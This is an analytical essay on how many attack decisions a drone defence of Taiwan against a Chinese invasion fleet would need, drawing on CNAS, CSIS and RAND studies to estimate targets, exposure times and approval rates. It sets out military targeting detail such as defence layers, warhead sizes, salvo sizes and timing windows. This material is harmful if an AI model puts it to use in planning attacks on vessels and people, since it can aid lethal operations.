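# How Many Attack Decisions a Drone Defence of Taiwan Would Need, and Whether People Could Approve Each One

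## The crossing, the drone defence and the argument from numbers

A drone defence of Taiwan is a proposed way of stopping a Chinese invasion fleet with thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, alongside mines and a smaller stock of missiles. The People's Republic of China has claimed the island since 1949 and reserves the option of taking it by force. Its leader, Xi Jinping, expects China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to be ready to invade by 2027, though Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, interpret that year as an internal benchmark rather than a date for war.

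A drone defence of Taiwan needs people to authorise its attacks. If the attacks come too fast for anyone to consider each one, commanders may have to authorise them in advance for a whole area or class of ship. Whether they would have to do so depends first on how the invasion is carried out and how the drones are used against it.

### The invasion in order

The war would start well before the fleet sails. In the sequence that Pettyjohn and Campbell draw from wargames and Chinese doctrine, the PLA first attacks Taiwan's satellites and digital networks and jams its navigation signals. It then launches thousands of air and missile strikes on aircraft, ships, launchers, radars and headquarters. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan to put little effort into blunting this bombardment, which would swamp its missile defences, and to concentrate on hiding and surviving. The strikes on headquarters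 and networks would also affect whether people could approve each attack, because they would hit the people who give approval and the links they use.

Hundreds of vessels would then cross the strait, which is about 170 km (roughly 100 miles) wide, under fighter cover and electronic jamming. Many of the troops would travel in amphibious ships, large vessels that carry smaller landing craft inside them. Warships, supply ships, decoys and boats of the maritime militia (civilian crews who work for the Chinese military) would sail around the amphibious ships, some using radar reflectors, false radio signals and heat sources to draw fire. The defender's sensors would therefore report many things the defender doesn't want to hit. From here on, "contact" means anything a sensor reports, and "target" means a vessel the defender wants to stop.

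The amphibious ships would stop somewhere between 5 and 40 km from the coast, beyond the reach of many of Taiwan's coastal weapons, and flood their internal docks. Landing craft and hovercraft would then leave in a fixed order while helicopters took off from the decks. Each large target would become several small ones, which would carry guns and shoulder-fired missiles at best and leave behind the warships' radars and long-range interceptors.

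Taiwan has few beaches that suit a large landing, and they are small, so the landing craft would arrive in waves of about 20. Each craft would then sit still while it unloaded. Airborne troops would land at about the same time to seize airfields and attack the coastal defenders from behind.

China's amphibious ships would have to make many trips to land an invasion force. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the navy's amphibious ships can carry about 19,000 troops at a time, whereas the Allies landed 156,115, including paratroopers, on the first day in Normandy in 1944. Requisitioned civilian vessels would bring supplies once the army held a stretch of coast. Early hits are worth the most because a ship that the defender disables on its first trip cannot deliver any of its later loads.

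### From an American delaying action to a Taiwanese defence

The name "hellscape" for a strait full of drones came from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which commands American forces in the region. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit Admiral Samuel Paparo, the command's present head, with first using it in June 2024, but Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail* credits his predecessor, Admiral John Aquilino, at a defence conference in August 2023. The earlier date looks right, because Aviation Week's *Invade Taiwan?* linked the word to the command while officials were still working out the details of a programme they had announced at that conference.

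That programme was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, launched to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, recall that Indo-Pacific Command had recently told the Pentagon's leaders how it could use such systems, and had ranked them first among the capabilities it wanted sped up. Aquilino gave the conference a benchmark of "1,000 targets for 24 hours." Responsible Statecraft (2023) took him to mean 1,000 drones in a day, but he said "targets", which is a larger ambition because stopping one ship may take many drones.

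Paparo described the idea publicly in an interview with Josh Rogin of the Washington Post. Taipei Times (2024) reported from that interview that American forces would flood the strait with thousands of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aerial drones as soon as the invasion force began to move. Paparo wanted this American hellscape to make the invaders miserable for a month and delay them until the main force arrived. His reason, which The Washington Times (2024) quoted, was that China wants "a short, sharp war" that ends before other countries can organise a response.

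Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, propose a version of the hellscape that Taiwan would run itself, without American help. Unless American troops are already on Taiwan, American drones must travel a long way. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) had pointed out that greater range and endurance make drones more expensive, which means fewer of them. Taiwan can launch small, cheap drones from its own shore. It may also have to fight alone, given President Trump's equivocal statements about coming to its aid.

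The task also changes when Taiwan owns the drones. A delaying action succeeds if it holds up the fleet for a month. Taiwan's drone defence has to keep the PLA from landing enough troops to conquer the island, and the Taiwanese officers approving attacks would have just come through the bombardment.

The drone defence is still a proposal. Taiwan's factories make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. The government's goal is 180,000 a year by 2028, and the concept calls for tens of thousands in use. Pettyjohn and Campbell judge from the limited public information that Taiwan's military still sees drones mainly as a way to watch and to aim other weapons.

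### Four layers

The concept divides the approach to Taiwan into four layers, adapting the "four rings" of *A Question of Balance*, a 2009 study by David Shlapak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Attacks grow denser towards the shore.

The outer layer runs from 80 to 40 km off the coast. Underwater vehicles would probably strike first. Some carry light torpedoes, and others work like mines with a counter that lets the first ships pass, which improves the odds of hitting a more valuable ship. Drone boats come next. Pettyjohn and Campbell want them to have a range of about 750 km, far more than the distance requires, so that they can start from several places, including the island's east coast, and converge from different directions. A boat might ram a hull at the waterline with 180 kg of explosive, or carry rockets, torpedoes or air-to-air missiles. The air attack would use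 one-way drones with a range of at least 300 km and warheads of 50 to 100 kg, mixed with decoys and a few cruise missiles.

An aerial drone of that size will rarely sink a ship. It can wreck the radars and radios, which may amount to a mission kill, damage that keeps a ship from doing its task without sinking it. The drones also use up Chinese interceptors, because crews facing a raid (a large mixed attack on part of the fleet) have little time to tell a decoy from a missile. Pettyjohn and Campbell give the example of a raid that combines 100 drones with 50 cruise missiles. Weapons working this far out, under jamming, have to handle their own navigation and terminal guidance, which is the sensing and steering in the last part of the run. Under the concept, they attack any ship they meet.

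Pettyjohn and Campbell call the zone between 40 and 5 km the muddy middle. The defence there would rely heavily on mines. Drone boats, small underwater vehicles and heavy multirotor drones would lay them, then lay more wherever the PLA cleared a path. The multirotors would need a new mine of 50 to 100 kg, because those in Taiwan's current family weigh 600 to 1,000 kg. The minefields would slow the landing craft and push them into predictable lanes, where attack drones with a range of 50 to 100 km would hit them in salvos of 15 to 20. A salvo is a group of weapons sent at one target or a small cluster of targets to arrive together, in this case from several directions. Loitering surface-to-air missiles, which circle an area until their optical sensors detect an aircraft, would keep Chinese planes and helicopters away.

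The third layer is the last 5 km to shore, which a landing craft crosses in about ten minutes, in plain view from land. Small teams of soldiers on rooftops or beside pickup trucks would use first-person-view drones (small drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera), quadcopters that drop bombs, laser-guided rockets and short-range antiship missiles. *Hellscape Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) describes these teams firing from windows and leaving before Chinese gunners can find them.

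The fourth layer is the beach, where the defenders would mine the exits and then fire on whatever stops. Antitank missiles, rockets and loitering munitions would target the landing craft and vehicles, small drones would target the infantry, and machine guns on uncrewed ground vehicles would cover the ways inland. Artillery would mostly not fire, because its shells could clear the defenders' own mines. Most of this combat is against people and vehicles, so it falls outside a count of targets at sea. The exception is a landing craft caught while unloading, because destroying it prevents all its later trips.

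### From detection to hit

Militaries call the steps in an attack a kill chain. The CNAS report of 2024 lists five: find a possible target, confirm what it is, locate it precisely, engage it with a weapon, and assess the result. A person's approval fits most naturally after the third step, when somebody knows what and where the target is but nobody has fired.

In the last 5 km the chain can run in that order. A soldier sees a landing craft, recognises it, and marks it in the drone's video. Ukrainian companies have built a simple "pixel lock" that keeps the drone flying to the marked point even if jamming cuts the link. The soldier has approved one weapon against one vessel, shortly before the hit.

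Farther out, approval would come before the target is confirmed and located. High-altitude drones or balloons over Taiwan and a picket line of small underwater vehicles that send short burst messages would find the fleet. They would give its position, speed and heading, but no reliable track on any single ship. A commander could approve a launch on that basis, and the weapon would then confirm and locate its target using its own onboard systems, tens of kilometres away. With a working link, a person could look at the picture the weapon sends back and approve a second time before the final run. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume in their planning that Taiwan will not have such links.

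With mines, approval comes even earlier, when someone orders the field laid, perhaps days before a ship arrives. Similarly, before the fleet appears, a commander can declare a kill box, which is a bounded area and period in which attacks on a class of target need no further approval.

So a person can approve an attack when declaring a zone or laying a minefield, at launch, during flight, or when the ship is picked out. An earlier approval can cover more attacks, but the person knows less about each one. Assessing the damage after a strike adds more decisions. A ship with a mission kill may still be afloat and look much as it did before, so a person or a rule written beforehand has to determine whether to send more drones at it.

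### The argument and its formula

The claim that a defence on this scale leaves no room for individual approval rests on a chain of premises:

1. There are many targets.
2. Time is short: each target stays within reach of a given class of weapon for a limited period, its exposure time.
3. Each target takes many weapons, because defences shoot some down, others miss, and not every hit disables a ship.
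4. Each attack needs its own approval from a person.
5. People cannot approve attacks as fast as these conditions require.
6. No other arrangement of approvers or approvals closes the gap. More people working in parallel would not do it, and neither would approvals that each cover more weapons.
7. Therefore commanders must give authority in advance, to subordinates or to weapons, to attack whatever meets stated conditions. This is pre-delegation.

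Officials and analysts tend to supply parts of the argument from numbers. Aquilino's yardstick combines a number of targets with a length of time. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, reported Hicks's view that the United States could not rely on human-operated weapons alone in a war with China and would need vast numbers of autonomous ones. That view concerns how many weapons a military can field and leaves open how many approvals those weapons would need. Pettyjohn and Campbell reach something close to pre-delegation mainly because of jamming. If an approval cannot reach the weapon, it makes little difference whether the defence needs ten an hour or ten thousand, so their case could hold even if the argument from numbers fails.

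The numbers of ships and weapons, the time available and the speed at which people can decide are all estimates. The requirement that each attack have its own approval is a rule somebody has chosen, and it is unclear without a definition of "attack", which could mean one drone, every drone in a salvo, or a raid on part of the fleet. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the defender must carry out every attack in the plan, though a slower defence that stopped fewer ships might still stop the landing.

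A formula makes the dependence on size explicit:

**decision rate = (targets × weapons per target) / (weapons covered by one approval × hours of exposure)**

or, in symbols,

**D = (N × w) / (c × T)**

D is the decision rate, the number of approvals needed per hour. N is the number of targets, w the number of weapons sent at each, c the number of weapons that one approval covers, and T the number of hours those targets are within reach. N and T have to describe the same group of ships, so each layer needs its own calculation, because the values for the whole fleet in the outer layer differ from those for a single wave of landing craft in the last 5 km. A ship that survives and comes back with a second load counts again. The argument's claim about human speed then becomes a comparison between D and the number of people with authority to approve, multiplied by the approvals each can give in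 an hour.

The real burden could exceed D for two reasons. First, the formula gives an average, but in the concept attacks come in bursts, because launch teams leave hiding only when air defences have driven off Chinese aircraft. Second, the formula counts approvals but not refusals. Rejecting a decoy or a fishing boat also takes time, and the strait has so many false contacts that refusals could take up much of an approver's hour.

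The term a commander can change by order is c. If each approval covers one weapon, c is 1 and the decision rate D is at its highest. If each covers every weapon sent at one ship, c equals w and D falls to N / T. D then no longer depends on the number of drones per ship, which is a large part of why the problem looks hopeless. If one approval covers every weapon sent into an area, c equals N × w and D is 1 / T, a single approval for the whole period. But an approval that wide is a kill box, which is already a form of pre-delegation. The premise that no other arrangement of approvals would work therefore depends on how many weapons and ships one approval can cover before it stops being a judgement about a particular attack.

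## Which vessels count as targets, and how many must be stopped

Estimates of how many vessels Taiwan would have to attack run from under a hundred to tens of thousands. Much of that spread comes from counting different things:

- every vessel in the invasion force, including warships and supply ships;
- the vessels that carry troops, vehicles or landing craft;
- the contacts that the defender's sensors would report, including decoys and bystanders;
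- the vessels that the defender has to stop for the landing to fail.

The people approving attacks would have to deal with the contacts. Whether the landing succeeds depends mostly on how many troop carriers get through and how early the defender stops the others.

### The ships China could send

China owns far more ships and boats than it would use in an invasion. Pettyjohn and Campbell put its navy at more than 140 major surface combatants (larger warships such as destroyers and frigates), but not all of them would sail with the landing force. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe an invasion wargame they ran 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. They kept part of the Chinese fleet in the south to block American ships arriving from that direction, and most of the teams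 playing China sent cruisers, destroyers and frigates east of Taiwan as a screen against aircraft and missiles.

China's other fleets have more vessels, though most are smaller. Lyle Goldstein of the think tank Defense Priorities thinks an invasion would use them heavily, and most of the counts below come from his *Target Taiwan* (2025).

| Fleet | Vessels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Navy: major surface combatants | over 140 | Pettyjohn and Campbell |
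| Large amphibious ships and civilian ferries in the CSIS wargame | 96 | Goldstein, from Cancian and colleagues |
| Coast guard | about 500, of which 300 are coastal patrol craft | Goldstein |
| Army: coastal patrol vessels and landing craft | over 250 | Goldstein |
| Maritime militia | over 5,000 in 2015 | Goldstein |
| Merchant ships | over 5,000 | Goldstein |
| Fishing vessels | over 400,000 | Goldstein |

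The last three rows overlap because the militia consists of civilian ships and their crews. Goldstein takes the militia figure from Henley's 2022 study for the U.S. Naval War College, which drew on Chinese data. Henley thinks the PLA sees civilian shipping as a central part of its plan rather than a stopgap. But these rows count the ships China owns, and it could load, crew and bring far fewer across the strait in a day.

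### The ships that carry troops

The most useful starting point for counting the vessels that matter most is 96. This fits the wargame's results. Cancian and colleagues report an average loss of 86 amphibious ships in their base case, or 90 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 96. Their count includes the navy's large landing ships and the big civilian ferries, but not the small craft that shuttle between ship and shore.

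The navy's own ships could carry about 19,000 troops in one trip, or 20,000 by Goldstein's estimate. China also has dozens of roll-on/roll-off ferries, which vehicles can drive on and off. Goldstein cites an estimate that they could bring China's sea transport capacity to more than a million tons. Ferries normally need a port, but in 2021 Defense News reported that one had a new ramp for launching amphibious vehicles offshore. By 2025 China was building landing barges so that ferries could unload without a port on a larger scale. The barges are 110 to 185 metres long and stand on legs that reach the seabed. They extend a bridge to the beach, and several can work together as a temporary pier.

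A ferry's importance as a target therefore changes during the invasion. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that merchant ships and artificial harbours would be easy targets until the PLA controls the beach and the area around it. From then on, a few barges might be more important targets than the ferries waiting to use them, because a ferry full of tanks can't unload without a barge or a port.

The newest amphibious ships can launch hovercraft and 60 amphibious armoured vehicles, according to Goldstein, so a defender who waits until such a ship stops offshore may face dozens of targets instead of one. The smaller craft are also valuable targets, because Pettyjohn and Campbell identify a major shortage of Chinese landing craft for the last few miles to shore.

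Warships should count as targets even though they carry few of the troops, because attacks on them make it possible to reach the troop carriers. In some of the wargame's longer runs, the amphibious fleet was still afloat when play ended, but Cancian and colleagues expected the defenders to destroy it within days or a week in most of these runs because the warships screening it to the east had taken such heavy losses.

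### What the sensors would report

The defender's sensors would pick up all of these vessels and others. A militia boat posing as a more valuable ship is hard to dismiss as a false alarm because it is a real vessel. China also has some practice at assembling large groups of boats. Goldstein cites Pentagon reporting on gatherings of Chinese fishing vessels, possibly dozens or even hundreds, near Whitsun Reef and the Natuna Islands in the South China Sea.

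China would decide how many decoys to send, so any figure here is an assumption. If two decoys or militia boats accompanied every target, 100 targets would produce 300 contacts. If one in a hundred of China's fishing boats joined the crossing, they would add 4,000 contacts.

The amount of ordinary traffic in the strait would depend on the warning time. Merchant ships and fishing boats would have time to leave if the bombardment started days before the fleet sailed. Goldstein expects China to hide its preparations well enough that Taiwan gets only hours of warning before the first missiles, and to load its ships during the strikes. More bystanders would then still be at sea when the fleet arrived, and every weapon that hit one would harm people outside the war and leave a target untouched.

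The rules of attack determine whether these extra contacts add to the approvers' work. If weapons attack any ship they meet, as in the outer layer, nobody has to tell a troop carrier from a trawler, but the number of attacks rises with the number of contacts, and decoys use up some of the weapons. If a commander wants to attack only targets, a person or a machine has to separate them from the other contacts first.

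### How many losses break the landing

The CSIS wargame is the most detailed public evidence on how many ships China could lose before an invasion fails. Cancian and colleagues set it in 2026. The teams gave general orders for each turn, which covered three and a half days. Rules based on past battles and weapons data then determined the losses.

The rules measured China's sealift in tons per turn instead of tracking waves of ships. Cancian and colleagues based the starting capacity on the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. The capacity fell as large ships sank, and supplies for the troops already ashore used up a growing part of what remained. When play ended, the project staff scored a run as a Chinese defeat if most of the amphibious fleet was gone and the troops ashore had not taken enough ports or airfields to keep major landings going.

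The base case used the assumptions the team considered most likely, including American intervention. The other cases changed some of these assumptions in China's favour or against it.

| Averages per run | Chinese ships lost | Battalions landed | Length of play | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic for Taiwan | 129 | 25 | 7 days | two decisive Chinese defeats |
| Base case | 138 | 37 | 14 days | two decisive defeats, one stalemate leaning against China |
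| Pessimistic for Taiwan | 113 or 120 | 60 | 21 days | mostly stalemates |

The 138 ships in the base case are the 86 amphibious ships and 52 other large warships. For losses in the pessimistic runs, Cancian and colleagues give 113 ships in a table and 120 in their text. The higher figure fits better with their description of these losses as 14 percent below the base case.

The number of ships sunk is, alone, a poor guide to whether an invasion fails. China lost nearly as many ships in the pessimistic runs as in the optimistic ones, yet it landed more than twice as many battalions. The main difference was timing. In the optimistic runs the defenders crippled the fleet in the first three days, but in some pessimistic runs it kept delivering troops for a month. Taiwan's army was also slower or less competent in many of the pessimistic runs, and other conditions varied too.

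The loss of 90 percent of the amphibious ships is also more than the defenders needed. They had no reason to stop shooting once the invasion was failing, so the wargame doesn't show how many losses it took to make the landing fail. Goldstein reports that when Taiwan fought alone in the same wargame, it sank only 16 percent of the amphibious fleet, or about 15 ships, and the landing succeeded. That run is a poor test of a drone defence, since Cancian and colleagues included only weapons that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field, but it does suggest that losing one ship in six would not stop China. Goldstein also notes that Argentina sank 15 percent of the British naval task group in the Falklands War of 1982 and still lost, and that some Chinese sources plan for casualties of 15 to 35 percent among the invading forces.

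So the breaking point lies somewhere between 16 and 90 percent, which is too wide a range to plan with. A simple calculation narrows it by taking account of the repeated trips. Suppose a fleet can carry L troops in one trip, and the defender stops a share q of the fleet on every outward crossing, before it unloads. The first crossing delivers L × (1 − q) troops, the second L × (1 − q)², and so on. However many trips the survivors make, the total never exceeds

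**L × (1 − q) / q**

For the navy's 19,000 troops per trip, the results are:

| Share stopped on each crossing | Most troops the fleet can ever deliver |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 171,000 |
| 25 percent | 57,000 |
| 33 percent | 38,000 |
| 50 percent | 19,000 |

These totals can be compared with the wargame's results, because Cancian and colleagues count a battalion as about 1,000 people. Stopping a third of the fleet on each crossing would hold the PLA to roughly 37 battalions, as in the base case, where the invasion failed. Stopping a quarter would allow about 60, as in the pessimistic runs, most of which ended in stalemate. For a fleet of 100 ships, that means stopping about 25 to 33 on the first crossing and the same share of the survivors on each later one.

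This is a rough guide, and it is probably too low. The wargame's totals include troops who arrived by air, and the 19,000 leaves out the ferries. Both mean that the defender would have to stop a larger share. The calculation also assumes that China doesn't capture a working port. Cancian and colleagues concluded that China would ultimately win if it could take ports and airfields and keep them running. The ferries could then bring in troops and armour much faster.

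Pettyjohn and Campbell judge that a mission kill that keeps an amphibious ship out of action for several days may be enough to slow or stall the invasion. The defence also doesn't have to rely on a single layer. RAND's 2009 plan used long-range missiles to thin the fleet, minefields to slow and damage the survivors, and short-range missiles to hit the landing craft on their final approach. If each of three layers at sea stopped 13 percent of the troops who reached it, together they would stop about a third.

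### If the first wave comes in small boats

Goldstein thinks a count based on large ships misses most of the invasion. In his scenario, the first troops ashore are infantry with little armour, who rely on aircraft, missiles and drones for firepower. He argues that this would work because most of the fighting would be in cities and mountains, where tanks are less useful. Infantry can travel in almost any vessel, so China could use coast guard ships, army patrol boats, trawlers, and small assault boats launched from merchant ships. The infantry could head for Taiwan's hundreds of small harbours as well as its few good beaches.

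A small boat might carry eight to ten soldiers, so moving the navy's 19,000 troops that way would take around 2,000 boats instead of a few dozen navy ships. Goldstein expects the campaign to involve thousands of vessels, and possibly tens of thousands of small boats. He notes that an expensive antiship missile makes sense against a large landing ship but not against a boat carrying ten people. Cheap drones weaken that objection because a defender can afford to send one at a boat, but the number of attacks somebody has to approve would still go up with the number of boats.

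Goldstein assumes that 300 coast guard vessels, each carrying 100 troops, cross once a day and that Taiwan stops 20 percent of them on every crossing. They land more than 70,000 troops in four days. Under the same assumptions, 200 army boats carrying 80 troops each land more than 50,000 in a week. By the end, Taiwan would have stopped about 335 of the 500 vessels, well over twice the ship losses in the CSIS base case, but some 120,000 soldiers would still have landed. To hold the two fleets to 46,000 troops in total, Taiwan would have to stop half of the remaining vessels on every crossing, starting with 250 on the first.

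Cancian and colleagues judged that small civilian craft would contribute little to an invasion. Their main example is Gallipoli in 1915, where the British landed only 300 to 400 tons of supplies a day, about a fiftieth of China's initial capacity in the wargame. The bottleneck was unloading on the beach, so more boats would not have helped much. They also cite one Gallipoli beach where 70 percent of the 2,500 British troops who landed from rowboats and a converted collier became casualties.

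Goldstein replies that Gallipoli was a badly planned operation with poor intelligence, and that China's soldiers won't be in rowboats. Many of its trawlers have steel hulls, crews used to rough water, and winches that could lower assault boats over the side. He concedes that China does not appear to have practised anything on this scale, that the crews have no combat training, and that small boats would suffer badly if Taiwan's defenders could still fire on them.

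Both sides are partly right, but about different stages of the invasion. A force that stays ashore for weeks needs a great deal of supplies, and Gallipoli is good evidence about that problem. It is weaker evidence about whether infantry can get ashore in the first day or two. Goldstein himself cites a simulation in a Chinese defence magazine which estimated that conquering Taiwan would take about 200,000 soldiers, 1,000 tanks, 2,000 armoured vehicles and 1,000 artillery pieces. Assault boats and trawlers can't carry the tanks, so the large ships would still have to come. The small boats would therefore add to the number of targets, mostly at the start, when the launch teams and the people approving attacks would have the least time.

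His scenario also depends on Chinese leaders accepting enormous losses, and it is hard to judge from outside whether they would. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military describes a large landing as China's most decisive option and its riskiest, according to a summary by Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service. According to the same summary, China's leaders think their forces are improving but are still unsure whether they could seize the island while holding off the United States. Leaders with those doubts might rather wait than send infantry across in fishing boats. But if they did decide to invade, spreading the troops over thousands of vessels might look safer to them than depending on 96.

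### Three cases for the calculation

The calculations that follow use three fleet sizes. They are round numbers chosen for convenience, and none is a forecast.

- **100 vessels.** This is close to the 96 large amphibious ships and ferries in the CSIS wargame, and a little above the 86 that China lost on average in the base case. It represents a defender who can pick out the main troop carriers and ignores everything else.
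- **300 vessels.** The 96 carriers and all 140 or so major warships come to about 236. The other 64 allow for landing barges, supply ships and some militia boats. Since part of the navy would be elsewhere, this case has room for more of these smaller vessels than the sum suggests.
- **1,000 vessels.** Adding the coast guard's 500 vessels and the army's 250 to the carriers and warships gives about 986. China would not send every one of them, but militia and fishing boats could easily take the place of those that stayed behind.

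Goldstein's figure of thousands of vessels exceeds the highest case. Defending against a fleet of 5,000 would require five times as many approvals per hour as defending against a fleet of 1,000, if nothing else changed.

All three cases cover only vessels crossing the strait, and leave out the landing craft and amphibious vehicles that the large ships launch near the coast. They also include no decoys or bystanders. If there were two of these for each target, the approvers would have to consider 300, 900 or 3,000 contacts.

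## How much time the defender has

If a hundred vessels crossed one by one over a week, Taiwan's defenders would face a few targets at a time. If they crossed together, all of them would be within reach for the same hour or two. Four lengths of time matter to the defence, and they are easy to mix up:

- the season, the part of the year when the strait is calm often enough to plan an invasion;
- the weather window, an unbroken period when wind, waves and tide allow a landing;
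- the crossing, from China's coast to Taiwan's;
- the exposure time, when the defender's weapons can reach a vessel.

The season lasts months and the exposure time can be minutes. Only the exposure time enters the formula for the decision rate, as T.

### The season

A common claim is that the strait suits an invasion only twice a year, in spring and autumn. Thompson (2025), in *Chinese Reluctance to Invade Taiwan and its Policy Implications*, names April and October as the best months. According to War on the Rocks' *A Strait Too Far* (2023), the security analyst Ian Easton prefers March to May and September to October. This fits his view, reported in Sky News' *Taiwan Invasion Unlikely For Now* (Cheshire, 2021), that only five months a year have good enough weather. The Economist's *America is massing troops near Taiwan to deter troublemaking by China* (2026) gives the usual reasons: gales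 raise high seas in autumn and winter, and strong currents and the occasional typhoon make summer crossings dangerous. Several weeks of calm and fog separate these periods.

Wind records support the spring half of this claim better than the autumn half. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Weather Windows for Offshore Wind in the Taiwan Strait*, used reconstructed hourly winds from 1960 to 2024 to work out when crews could build and repair wind farms off Taiwan's west coast. They counted one window for every 12 hours in a row in which the wind 100 metres above the sea stayed below 12 metres per second (43 km/h). April to September averaged more than 40 windows a month, over twice the winter figure, and summer was the calmest part of the year. A 30-day month can hold at most 60 windows, so from April to September the strait was calm by this measure about two-thirds of the time.

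October is not in that group, and its count is probably too high. The supplement to *Operational Weather Windows for Offshore Wind in the Taiwan Strait* compares the reconstructed winds with more detailed Taiwanese data for 2018 to 2023. The reconstruction overcounted by about six windows in October and nearly eight in November, but by fewer than three in summer.

Typhoons remain a good reason to avoid summer, because a single storm could catch a fleet at sea or cut off troops who have just landed, whatever the average conditions. Summers with more typhoons had fewer calm windows, though the correlation was moderate (−0.36). Still, the PLA practises landings in July and August. *Island Blitz*, a scenario from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), assumes that Chinese leaders would choose summer for its tides and the readiness of their conscripts.

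The period suitable for a crossing is therefore longer than two short seasons. April to September looks usable, with interruptions for typhoons, while October looks less suitable than its reputation suggests. The winter months still have some 12-hour spells of calm, which might be long enough for a single crossing but would be a poor basis for a campaign.

### How calm, and for how long

Wind-farm limits are only a stand-in for landing limits, and none of these sources gives a wave limit for Chinese landing craft. The supplement's wave limits for civilian vessels are 1 to 2.2 metres for boats that carry crews to turbines, 1.8 metres for heavy-lift vessels and 3.5 metres for cable layers. The floating pier that the American military built off Gaza in 2024 could work only in swells below five feet (1.5 metres), according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Likely to End Gaza Aid Pier Mission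 Within Days*. Bad weather kept it from running for more than a week at a time.

How rough the sea can be for a landing probably depends on the most delicate step. A large ferry can sail through waves that would make it dangerous to send vehicles down a ramp into the sea. Chinese exercises don't show what that limit is. In *China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings*, Wang, Bernardo and colleagues (2026) studied satellite images of a large exercise in August 2025 in which ferries launched amphibious vehicles offshore. The sea was fairly calm, and they doubt that commanders would risk people and equipment in rough water just to make peacetime training more realistic.

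High water comes about twice a day, and a commander who wants to land at high water has to bring the landing craft in close together. The spring weather that calms the sea can also bring fog, which could shorten the defender's time even more. For the final run to the shore, the concept relies on soldiers and cameras at sea level, which can spot a vessel about 5 km away on a clear day. A landing craft at 15 knots would then be in view for about eleven minutes. If fog cut visibility to 1 km, it would be in view for about two.

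A 12-hour window is long enough to cross at 15 knots and start unloading, but too short to return for a second load. Repeated trips need several calm days in a row. These stretches are rarer than single windows, and a monthly count of windows doesn't show how often they occur.

### What barges and ferries change

China's new landing barges, which stand on the seabed, make unloading less dependent on the weather. Erickson (2025), in *Shuiqiao Bridge Barges Expand & Extend PRC Amphibious Landing Capabilities, Threatening Taiwan*, reports that each barge's bridge is 120 metres long and can reach over mud, seawalls and other obstacles. He thinks China learned from the failure of the Gaza pier and from its own exercises with floating causeways, which were sensitive to weather. Three barges together form a pier about 820 metres long (Dahm and Shugart, 2025, *Bridges Over Troubled Waters*), but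 even that may be too short for some coasts (Domino Theory, *Are China's Invasion Barges Too Short*).

The barges would probably arrive after the first assault. Taipei Times (2025) quoted Wei Dongxu, a military commentator on Chinese state television, as saying they would appear once China's forces effectively controlled the air and sea. They would let ferries keep unloading in rougher weather, although Dahm and Shugart warn that the bottleneck might move inland, to the roads out of the landing area. The barges would not shorten the crossing. A barge also has to stay in place on its legs while ferries unload, so the people approving attacks would have far more time to consider attacking it than they would for a landing craft approaching the beach.

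Large ferries carry more per trip, so China could move the same force in fewer crossings and would need a shorter run of good weather. Civilian landing craft might also reduce the time the force is exposed to attack. China Maritime Studies Institute's *Flooding the Zone* (2026) reports that the PLA used them to take military vehicles directly to shore in July and August 2025. A vessel that sails straight to the beach avoids the stop that an amphibious ship makes offshore to launch smaller craft, so the defender loses the chance to hit a large ship while it waits there.

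### The crossing, layer by layer

Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that most landing craft travel at 15 knots, or about 28 km/h, over the last 5 km. The table applies that speed to the whole crossing and also includes cases for 10 and 20 knots. All three speeds are assumptions, and a mixed fleet that stays together can't go faster than its slowest ship.

| Distance | 10 knots | 15 knots | 20 knots |
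|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strait, 170 km | 9.2 hours | 6.1 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Last 80 km | 4.3 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Outer layer, 40 km | 2.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Middle layer, 35 km | 1.9 hours | 1.3 hours | 57 minutes |
| Last 5 km | 16 minutes | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |

Speed matters less than the number of targets. Exposure time in the outer layer differs by a factor of two between the slow and fast cases, whereas the plausible number of targets varies by a factor of ten. Hovercraft are an exception because, at their top speed of 60 knots, they would cover the last 5 km in 2.7 minutes.

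These figures cover sailing time in one direction. A large amphibious ship that stops in the middle layer would be within reach for more than 1.3 hours. It would also sail back through the outer layer to collect its next load, which at 15 knots would give the defender another 1.4 hours to attack it.

The defender has less time to decide than the target is exposed, because the weapon takes time to reach it. Pettyjohn and Campbell's figures for the Hellfire missile imply about 11 seconds to cover 5 km. A small drone flying at 150 km/h would need two minutes, nearly a fifth of the time a landing craft takes for its final run. A drone boat coming round from the east coast might have to travel 200 km, which would take 3.6 hours at an assumed 30 knots. A fleet moving at 15 knots would cover 100 km in that time. For the boat to meet the fleet halfway through the outer layer, 60 km from Taiwan, the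 defender would have to launch it when the fleet was only about 10 km from China.

### How many arrive together

Exposure time describes one vessel. The load on the defender also depends on how closely the others follow. On average, the number of vessels within reach at any moment equals the number entering per hour multiplied by the hours each one stays. For 100 vessels crossing the outer layer at 15 knots, that gives:

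| Time over which they enter | Vessels within reach at once | Time until the last one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 | 1.4 hours |
| 6 hours | about 24 | 7.4 hours |
| 24 hours | about 6 | 25.4 hours |

With 1,000 vessels, the numbers within reach would be 1,000, 240 and 60. A large fleet that arrives gradually can therefore be easier to handle than a small one that arrives all at once.

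China has good reasons to keep its ships together, because escorts can protect a tight group more easily and the first troops ashore need others right behind them. But a thousand vessels can't leave port at once, and boats of different speeds spread out along the way. The real pattern would probably fall between the first two rows of the table.

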